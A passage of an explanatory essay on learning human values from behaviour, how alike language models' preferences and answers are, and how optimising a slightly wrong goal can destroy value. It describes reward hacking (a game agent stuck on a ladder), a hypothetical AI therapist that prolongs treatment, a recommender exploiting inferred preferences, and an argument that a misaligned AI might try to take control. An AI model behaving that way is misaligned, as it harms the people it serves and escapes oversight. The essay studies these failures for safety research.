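Here s′ is the situation that follows s, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ can assign any number to each situation. Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 1 when Ana is at her desk and 0 elsewhere. Under the new function, she gains an extra point when she sits down and loses it when she gets up. Any evening that begins and ends away from the desk has the same total as before, so she behaves in the same way. One assistant could conclude that sitting down to write is a treat and stopping is painful, and the other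 that neither matters to her, but they would still make the same plans.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that expert behaviour identifies rewards only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite sets of situations and actions to much more general sets, and adds that behaviour also doesn't identify the rewards for anything that never happens. If Ana's reward depended only on her situation and not on what she did in it, her behaviour would identify it up to a constant in some environments, but that is another assumption her behaviour can't confirm.

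Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Shaping is harmless in this sense, and most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best plan in the environment where the learner collected them. But when the environment changes, reward functions that fit the same data can lead to different plans.

Suppose an evening at the desk gives Ana a good page half the time and a bad page half the time. A function that gives 2 for a good page and 0 for a bad one makes the evening worth 1 on average. So does a function that gives 0 for a good page and 2 for a bad one, so her decision to write is consistent with both. If an assistant then helps her so well that every page is good, her evenings are worth 2 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes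 in this way, behaviour in one environment can leave them almost unconstrained wherever another environment works differently. This matters a great deal for a very capable assistant, because much of its help would change what Ana's actions lead to.

Asking Ana whether she prefers good pages to bad ones would easily close this gap. According to Skalse and colleagues, combining kinds of data that leave different gaps always reduces the ambiguity. But most kinds seem to leave similar gaps within a single environment, so observing Ana's behaviour in several environments may help more.

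Impatience causes a different problem. Most work in this field assumes exponential discounting, which reduces a reward by the same fraction for each step of delay. Studies of behaviour suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30, each a step after the last. With k at 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

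$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the original plan. A naive person joins but never exercises, and a sophisticated person foresees this, so she doesn't join. Ana plans at breakfast to write but watches videos at ten, so she looks naive.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments of the kind they study, the behaviour of someone like Ana fits reward functions under which different plans would be best for a person who discounted exponentially. An assistant planning for her as if she were consistent over time could not work out the right plan from her behaviour, even if it knew her pattern of impatience exactly.

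No real person fits any of these models exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a perfect model of how human preferences produce behaviour, so they ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. Assistants that understood psychology better might therefore disagree less about what Ana wants.

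### Values as something to discover

On the most optimistic view, we should expect two learners with the same evidence to infer the same goal. Ana's values are facts about a person, and a system good enough to do science would study them as it studies anything else. It would form hypotheses, test them, and distrust its model of her in conditions where it hadn't checked it. Chemists' data also fit endless theories, yet chemists agree about what table salt is made of. A scientific learner would also have much more evidence than Ana's evenings, including other people with similar brains and everything known about how those brains work. It could dismiss the idea that Ana wants the opposite of everything she pursues, because that would be a very strange way for an animal to work, and nothing known about the brain suggests it.

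This answers the silly explanations well, but the plausible ones less well. Rival theories in chemistry usually predict different results eventually, whereas the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe predict the same behaviour in every situation. Brain measurements might distinguish them, for example by showing that Ana feels dread when she opens her draft, but someone would still have to decide whether the dread counts against writing the novel or is an obstacle to something she wants. Using our evolutionary past to separate goals from errors wouldn't work either because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, it would assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, and they aren't.

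The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a different reason to expect agreement. It holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to almost any learner. For example, anyone predicting what a gas will do is better off tracking its temperature and pressure than the position of each molecule. If "what Ana values" is such a summary, very different learners might all arrive at it because it predicts so much of what she does.

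That could well be true without settling what an assistant should do. Several useful concepts are closely related, such as what Ana enjoys, what she seeks out and what she would defend in an argument with her sister. Two assistants might learn all of them and still disagree about which one "satisfy her preferences" refers to.

Perhaps designers could leave that question to the AI system as well. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Bostrom's example of an agent that has to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Its final goal stays the same while its beliefs about what that goal is change. It might be 3% confident in one utility function and 17% confident in another, and act on the average of the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each, while it investigates. An agent told to promote Ana's "wellbeing" would similarly have to find out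 what the word refers to. Two such agents with the same evidence and the same starting assumptions should reach the same conclusion.

The envelope makes this look easier than it is, because the words inside show who guessed correctly. In general the agent needs a standard for judging candidate goals, and Petersen notes that specifying one brings back much of the original difficulty. He also describes a temptation he calls "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, in which someone adjusts her desires to fit her beliefs. For example, she can't reach the grapes, so she decides she never wanted them. An agent that can revise its estimate of its own goal may drift towards goals that are easy to achieve. An assistant might come to believe that Ana's wellbeing consists of videos because videos are easy to supply.

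### Whether there is one answer to find

These arguments all depend on there being a single set of values to discover. The main objection is that nobody's brain contains a list of values. Ana is a physical creature whose behaviour we can describe as pursuing goals, but inferring her values from that description requires decisions. We have to decide whether her craving at ten o'clock is part of her or something that happens to her, and which statement should count if she says one thing in spring and another in autumn. Two learners could know every fact about her brain and still decide differently.

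In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a defender of the idea replies that Ana needn't already have a true utility function. We could in principle rank everything she might do, take the best course of action and find a function that it maximises. A critic answers that "best" relies on a standard nobody has properly described. The defender also assumes that such a ranking exists, which Chang and Wang would dispute for the choice between the novel and the sister.

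Some interpretations of Ana are still better than others. On almost any sensible reading of her record, she loves her sister and doesn't want to be ill. Good learners would probably agree about most of her life and disagree mainly where she herself is divided. Unfortunately, she is divided at ten in the evening, when the assistants have the most to decide.

Even complete agreement would only give the assistants the same belief about Ana. The agent with the envelope acts on what it learns because its designers gave it a goal that refers to the envelope's contents. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a system could learn the same things without having such a goal. A video company's recommendation system could infer just as accurately as either assistant that Ana would rather be writing, and use that to pick the best moment to send her another clip.

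## Whether today's language models come to share values and answers

Companies have released more than a hundred language models, and researchers can put the same questions to all of them. Some experiments make models choose between outcomes to see which they favour. Others ask for something with many good answers, such as a metaphor, to see whether different models produce the same one. Neither kind asks a model to work out what a particular person wants. But where Ana's record leaves a gap, an assistant has to guess, and models that favour the same outcomes and produce the same ideas would probably guess alike.

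### How choices become a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to get a probability for each choice, so a model that always picked "A" counted as indifferent between the two outcomes.

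They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. In their version, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here z is the gap between the average utilities relative to how much the two utilities vary, and Φ uses the normal curve to turn z into a probability. If x's utility averages 1, y's averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. The researchers find the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices, then test them on choices they left out of the fitting.

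Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had more similar utilities. The researchers call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training text causes it.

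Some of the rise may be an effect of measurement, because weaker models chose less consistently and noise makes any two rankings look less alike. If two weak models had identical values, but noise made up half the variation in each one's measured utilities, the correlation between them would be only about 0.5. With 5% noise, it would be 0.95, even though their values hadn't changed. Measuring each model twice and comparing the two results would show how much of the convergence is real.

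High similarity can also hide the disagreement that matters most to Ana. If one model gives the novel, the sister and the videos utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 0, 1 and −1, their similarity is 0.5. Adding a serious illness, which both models put at −10, raises the similarity to 0.99, though they still disagree about the novel and the sister. A long list with many easy comparisons could make models look closer than they are on the hard ones.

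### Whether the rankings hold up

Small changes to a question can change a model's answer. Shu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options, or negating a statement, made answers less consistent, according to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models belong to the models or come from the survey's design, and concluded that current survey methods have significant limitations.

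Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They asked for each comparison in both orders, which cancels a simple bias towards the first option, and found that larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven recent models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic. That is good evidence of a stable ranking within one format, but it doesn't show that a new wording would produce the same ranking.

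*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings fits a model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. If so, a model might rank the novel first under one ordering and the sister first under another, and a single fitted utility function would average the two into a ranking that the model rarely acts on.

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety applied a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, for its *AI Values Dashboard*. The models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries in response to several wordings, such as which of two people they trust more or care about more, and they see every pair in both orders. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) describes the resulting rankings as near-identical across models. So the similarity that Mazeika and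 colleagues reported seems to extend to newer systems, at least for forced choices about well-known names.

A model's choices between pairs of sentences may be a poor guide to what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between its models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices among real tasks and found that models diverged when they could act freely. It also cites Buchanan and Foster, who found that every model they tested avoided risk in economic settings, but to very different degrees. That difference alone could lead two assistants to disagree about the gamble on Ana's novel.

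### The same metaphor from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looks at what models write when there is no right answer. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

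The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models said it was a river, and a smaller group of answers used a weaver.

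These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how alike two different answers normally are. Jiang and colleagues mention, only as a reference for the scale, that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and style. Some remains unexplained, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did.

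Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the time metaphors by what they compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of answers from 43 of the original models, and the weaver in only 3%. The river also appeared in 81% of their own sample from 15 newer models. The answers therefore had one main idea rather than two, and were, if anything, more concentrated than first described. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is also a very old human metaphor, and that neither study shows how often people would choose it.

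Parikh's experiment avoids embeddings and includes a comparison with people. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word replies, and repeated each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies to the tree prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and when the models were asked to pick a word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

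For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with earlier studies of American students, who had listed as many examples as they could. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students began with oak. The comparison is imperfect, since the students were a narrow group from around 2004 and were doing a slightly different task, but the gap is large. Countries were an exception, as most students named their own, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France and Canada.

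Even when a model avoids the usual answer, it tends to give the same alternative as other models. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. Asking for originality helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more unusual metaphors, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. If Ana's assistant suggested an evening writing class and two other assistants agreed, their agreement might show little more than that language models tend to recommend writing classes.

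### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used Jiang's 100 open-ended requests and a psychology test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe. They grouped the models by release date and compared only those from different companies. On the psychology test, the average distance between answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

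Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a similar trend with embeddings, but not with more detailed measures. Among 15 mostly small models from five families, the distance between models' whole-answer embeddings fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, while the distance measured by matching answers sentence by sentence rose by nearly 10%. The sentence measure correlated more closely with human judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42 for the embeddings).

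Parikh's one-word answers show no general trend once small and large models are separated. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the latest Claude models became less so. These studies support the claim that current models share a great deal, but not that they are steadily becoming the same. The difference between the measures matters in practice for Ana, because two assistants could both tell her to protect her writing time, which would count as agreement when their answers are compared by embedding, and then disagree about whether she should cancel Sunday dinner with her sister.

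### Why models might be alike

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue a huge amount of text, much of which rival companies also use. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant, first by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually from preferences or rewards. Either stage could lead models to similar values and answers. So could training one model on another's output, or greater capability, if better reasoning leads to the same conclusions.

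In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how much fine-tuning can do. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with no other training on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on topics they did not plan to test. This was enough to bring out favourite metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though much less so for hope. In another run, they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, but the river was still the model's most common metaphor for time, at 48%. The model learned the sandwich metaphor only after they repeated the example five to seven times, whereas one example was enough to reinforce a metaphor it already favoured.

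Pretraining therefore seems to supply many of the favourites. Parikh found something similar in models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. Given a short list of the answers most popular across all 105 models, the pretrained versions already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. The favourites aren't just the most common words in general use, since the winning answer was the most common of the words the models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories.

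Post-training then makes a model give its most common answer much more often. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most popular answer 23% of the time after pretraining and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of that increase comes simply from learning to answer questions. But post-training can also introduce a new top answer. The same model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was the most common answer, at 14%. Much depends on these later stages of training. Two DeepSeek models share a pretrained base, but one is fairly conventional and the other is among the three most unusual in Parikh's sample.

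There is less evidence on copying. Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than expected from their general tendencies. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would shared data or a shared training recipe. Patel and colleagues say their trend could also reflect copying between companies, shared data or common techniques, and that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

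Capability is the explanation most relevant to very capable optimisers, but its effect is the hardest to isolate because more capable models also tend to be newer, trained on more of the same text and given more post-training. It is also unclear why greater intelligence would favour oak over birch, since both are correct. In one test that held training fixed, Parikh switched off reasoning in 25 models that can reason before answering, and 22 of them gave more varied answers. This is some evidence that reasoning makes a model's answers more conventional, perhaps because the reasoning includes working out which answer people expect, but it is not evidence that reasoning uncovers better values.

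Separating the four explanations would require training models from scratch. Researchers could prepare two collections of text with no documents in common and remove anything written by a language model. The collections should come from different languages or periods, because separate documents from one culture can still teach the same preferences. Researchers could then train models of several sizes on each collection, giving half the models one kind of post-training and half another. If similarity depended mostly on which collection the models were trained on, shared text would be the main cause. If it depended mostly on the kind of post-training, post-training would be the main cause. If larger models were more alike even when they shared neither, capability would be the best explanation, as we would expect under the natural abstraction hypothesis. To test for copying, researchers could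 add one model's output to another's training data and check whether the second model picked up the first's rare answers.

### One person, several assistants

The most direct way to answer the question about Ana would be to give several models the same person's record and compare their plans. The experiments on parrots, metaphors and trees measure something else.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant here because it studies a language model's judgements about what a person wants. Suppose a model estimates that Ana would pay $50 for a train ticket to see her sister and $20 for an app that blocks videos. It should also estimate that she would pay $30 to exchange the app for the ticket. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise judgements like these. Two assistants built on the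 same model could therefore have different utility functions for Ana just because they asked it different questions.

A good version of the direct test would have each model plan Ana's week several times, since differences between models mean little unless they exceed the differences between one model's own attempts. It would also need other people's records, because the models might agree about Ana only by giving everyone the same stock advice, such as getting up earlier and leaving the phone in the kitchen. Their agreement would show that they had inferred the same goal only if they gave different people different plans and agreed about who should get which. Human advisers could plan from the same records, to show how much agreement the evidence itself produces. Some of the records should come from people torn between two goods, as Ana is between the novel and her sister, because almost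 any competent adviser would agree about the easy cases.

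## What happens when an optimiser's goal is slightly wrong

Suppose both assistants reach the same conclusion about what Ana values, and it is almost right. It covers her novel, her health and her job, but leaves out her sister. A friend with this misunderstanding would do some good and a little harm, and Ana would soon correct him. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a very capable optimiser with the same misunderstanding to do far more damage.

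### Why value might be fragile

The argument has three premises: a very capable system's goal will be at least slightly wrong, the system will optimise for that goal intensely, and intense optimisation for a slightly wrong goal leads to the loss of most of what people value.

Errors in the goal seem likely. An assistant that infers Ana's goal from her record has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and writing the goal down is no easier. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare the task to drafting a contract. Contracts routinely leave things out because the parties overlook them, can't enforce them or find them too much work to spell out.

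The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even a slight error in an optimiser's goal would do great harm. His examples each remove one value from an otherwise complete set. Without boredom, a mind might find one excellent experience and repeat it for ever. A mind that cared about the feeling of novelty, but not about novelty itself, could spend eternity on something dull while feeling that it was making discoveries. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether this was possible.

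According to Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He calls trying to list such qualities a fool's errand, and adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. If so, many differences between two sets of values would be tolerable, and the danger would come mainly from losing one of a few essential qualities.

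Others apply value fragility to any two value systems that differ even slightly, including those of two people. On this view, Ana's sister, who thinks novels are vanity, would have good reason to fear Ana's ideal world. An AI system with slightly inhuman values would also rate a future run by people as poorly as people would rate the future it preferred, which would give it a reason to try to take control even with a modest chance of success.

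One commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, suggested that a system could rebuild whatever was missing. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but someone who lost them all could build a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win. Another commenter replied that people's values don't serve some further aim. Ana loves her sister for her own sake, so an assistant couldn't work out the sister's importance from the rest of the list, as it could if Ana loved her only as a means to something else.

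### When the goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of case mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. An AI system receives a proxy, a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and pursues it as far as resources allow. Each attribute has a minimum level.

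They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an assistant has done everything possible for the novel, and Ana still sees her sister once a month. Cancelling one visit would free an afternoon for writing and raise the assistant's score, so it can't have done everything possible. The assistant would cut the visits even though its goal doesn't penalise them, because they take up time and add nothing to its score.

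Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, it will end up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

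The general pattern, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. More publications ordinarily mean more good research, and at first this stays true under pressure to raise the count. Then the staff run out of time and start publishing variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

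### When that is worse than doing nothing

An attribute can fall to its floor without making the overall result worse than before. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows this with an example about happiness and beauty, which works equally well for Ana's novel and her sister. Let x be how far Ana gets with her writing and y how close she is to her sister. Her life is worth x + y to her, and her time and energy limit her to

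$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0$$

Each further step in either direction takes twice the resources of the one before. Her highest possible total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 each for the novel and the sister. An assistant that maximises x alone gets her 4.25 for the novel and 0 for the sister, so her total is 4.25.

If Ana starts with 3 of each, the assistant makes her life worse, because her total was already 6. The harm may not be visible at first, because she has some time to spare. If the assistant uses that up before touching anything else, her total rises to 6.58. Then it starts taking time from her sister. When y has fallen to 2, Ana's total is back at 6, and it keeps falling after that.

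But if she starts with 2 of each, her total is 4, and the same assistant leaves her slightly better off. She was using only 8 of her 20 units and wasting the rest on videos, so even pursuing a crude goal was an improvement.

Neth calls one condition that guarantees harm "Actual Balance". It holds when the goal leaves out something that is above its minimum today, and every possible future with that thing at its minimum is worse than today. It holds if Ana starts with 3 of each, because no future without her sister scores above 4.25, but it fails if she starts with 2. An assistant with an incomplete goal is therefore more dangerous to someone whose life is already going well in ways the goal leaves out.

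Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the stronger claim that the losses can be arbitrarily large. This is true in Neth's example if we lower the minimum. Suppose Ana's relationship with her sister can sink to −10, with years of lawsuits and silence. An assistant that maximises x will let it sink that far, because this frees a tiny amount of effort for the novel. The relationship loses 10 units and the novel gains 0.07, rising from 4.25 to 4.32, so Ana's total falls from 4.25 to −5.68.

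The size of the loss depends on how low that floor is. A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) makes the similar point that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. Neth objects that there may be no such region. He also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which they call compactness, rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is one. Actual Balance avoids this problem because it depends only on how Ana ranks the possibilities, not on the numbers attached to them.

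Sometimes an omission does no harm. Suppose Ana has 5 hours, and an hour with her sister is always worth twice as much as an hour of writing her novel. An assistant whose goal left out the novel would give all 5 hours to her sister, which is what Ana should want.

Neth also weighs the harm from a bad proxy against the burden of finding a better goal. In the first example, maximising x alone leaves Ana about 2.4 below the best she could have. Learning what else she cares about is therefore worthwhile if the annoying questions or lost privacy make her worse off by less than 2.4. Neth warns that all these results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so Ana can't learn from them whether she has weeks or decades to notice.

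### When the goal weighs things wrongly

An assistant might know about both the novel and the sister but get their relative importance wrong. Neth mentions such proxies but does not analyse them. We can analyse one by changing the weight on the novel in his example while keeping Ana's true utility at x + y.

| What the assistant maximises | Novel (x) | Sister (y) | Total for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
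| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3x + y | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 9x + y | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| x alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Tripling the novel's weight is a serious misunderstanding of Ana, yet it leaves her total only about 6% below the best possible. The loss is small because each further step with the novel takes more resources than the last, while the first few steps with her sister take few. But once the novel's weight reaches 19, including her sister in the goal makes no difference.

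Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They consider goals that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade those attributes off differently from how people would. An agent with such a goal ends up somewhere on the trade-off frontier, the set of options where no attribute can be improved without worsening another. The paper shows that any point on this frontier, including the one people like least, is the best point for some such goal. In its example, a restaurant's AI agent cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but still buys the cheapest ingredients it can find to serve as many meals as possible.

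How bad this is depends on the worst point on the frontier. In Neth's example that point is worth 4.25, so a goal that includes both the novel and the sister can do as much harm as one that leaves out the sister, but no more. Even then Ana keeps almost two-thirds of the best total, so it is hard to say she loses most of the value.

She keeps that much because her two goods add up. Suppose instead that each is worth little to her without the other, so that her utility is x multiplied by y. The best plan is then worth 11.0, and the plan that ignores her sister is worth nothing. The assistant that maximises 3x + y still gives her 9.1, but the one that maximises 9x + y gives her only 4.2. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to multiplication than to addition, since on his view discoveries that nobody experiences are worth almost nothing. In Neth's model, an omission is disastrous if the other values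 depend on the missing one, or if the missing value can sink very low. Otherwise the loss may be moderate.

### When the goal is right almost everywhere

A goal can also be correct in nearly every case and badly wrong in one. Cross and colleagues study this with a precise definition of an optimiser. It starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and shifts those probabilities according to a goal g. With no optimising power, it changes nothing. As its power k grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states that score as high as possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, where p(x) is the initial probability of state x:

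$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight on. If either turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values match theirs except for the crash:

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
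| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The same error is almost harmless in a weak optimiser but disastrous in a strong one. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the expected value to people is 0.50. A Boltzmann optimiser with a power of 1 lowers it only to 0.49, which would be easy to miss. At a power of 10 it is 0.26, and the trains crash 70% of the time. An optimiser of the same power with the correct values would achieve 0.87. With the slightly wrong goal, the expected value approaches 0 as power increases further.

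Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if any optimiser pursuing it, from any starting point, would drive the expected value to people down to its lowest possible level once it had enough power. They prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a goal that is wrong about just one state can be catastrophic. For example, a world of ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still prefer the worst. If people rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic goal usually has to be wrong about all of those and one more, so people are safer when they rate more states as perfect.

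The problem is worse in a world that varies continuously. Some catastrophic goal passes the test, however strict the test is and however rarely it lets the agent's values differ noticeably from people's. Cross and colleagues construct such a goal by taking people's true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst point. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will find the spike, even though sampling is unlikely to.

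These theorems show that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this: they describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that most natural goals that pass a strict test would be close to people's values. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. We could assume that simpler goals are more likely, but the estimate would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. The same problem limits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about Ana's evenings.

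It also matters what "slightly wrong" means. Suppose the agent's values were never wrong by more than ε about any state at all. Let a be the best state for people and b the agent's favourite. Then, with f as people's values,

$$f(b) \ge g(b) - \varepsilon \ge g(a) - \varepsilon \ge f(a) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the agent's goal differs from true value by at most ε = 0.05 in every state, the agent's favourite state is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, however powerful the agent is. But tests usually measure the average error, and an error that is small only on average can lead to a much worse outcome. Nobody can check every state, and a powerful optimiser is likely to seek out the strange ones that nobody thought to check.

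### When the goal mistakes a means for an end

Optimisers that learn from people's choices are especially prone to mistaking means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

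Marklund and colleagues use a model with three states to show how a small confusion of this kind can lead to a very bad outcome. In Ana's case, the states are waiting for a book idea, revising, and having a finished book. Each week she waits, there is a 1% chance that an idea arrives. She then has to spend a week revising, which she hates and which is worth −1 to her. The next week she has a finished book, worth 100, and then she goes back to waiting. If she always moves on when she can, she averages about 0.97 a week.

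Now suppose the assistant notices that she chooses to revise and concludes that a week of revision is worth 5 to her. It calculates that moving on is worth about 1.03 a week on average and that revising for ever is worth 5, so it keeps her revising. This is actually worth −1 a week to her, the worst average possible in this model. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and opportunities for it are rare enough.

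Here the assistant can collect the reward for revision every week. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts the extra reward when Ana moves on.

Common methods of learning rewards are prone to this mistake. They assume that people choose whatever is most rewarding now, but people often choose what will lead to something better. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps this way, the standard method learns how promising each state is and treats that as how good the state is in itself.

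Something similar has already happened in the computer game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, and then for longer each time. An AI therapist that treated each short success as the goal could repeat the one-minute exercise for ever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

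The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real cases. They suggest two warning signs, both of which apply to novels: the real reward can't come often, and some unpleasant step towards it can be repeated as often as the agent likes.

### What happens in trained language models

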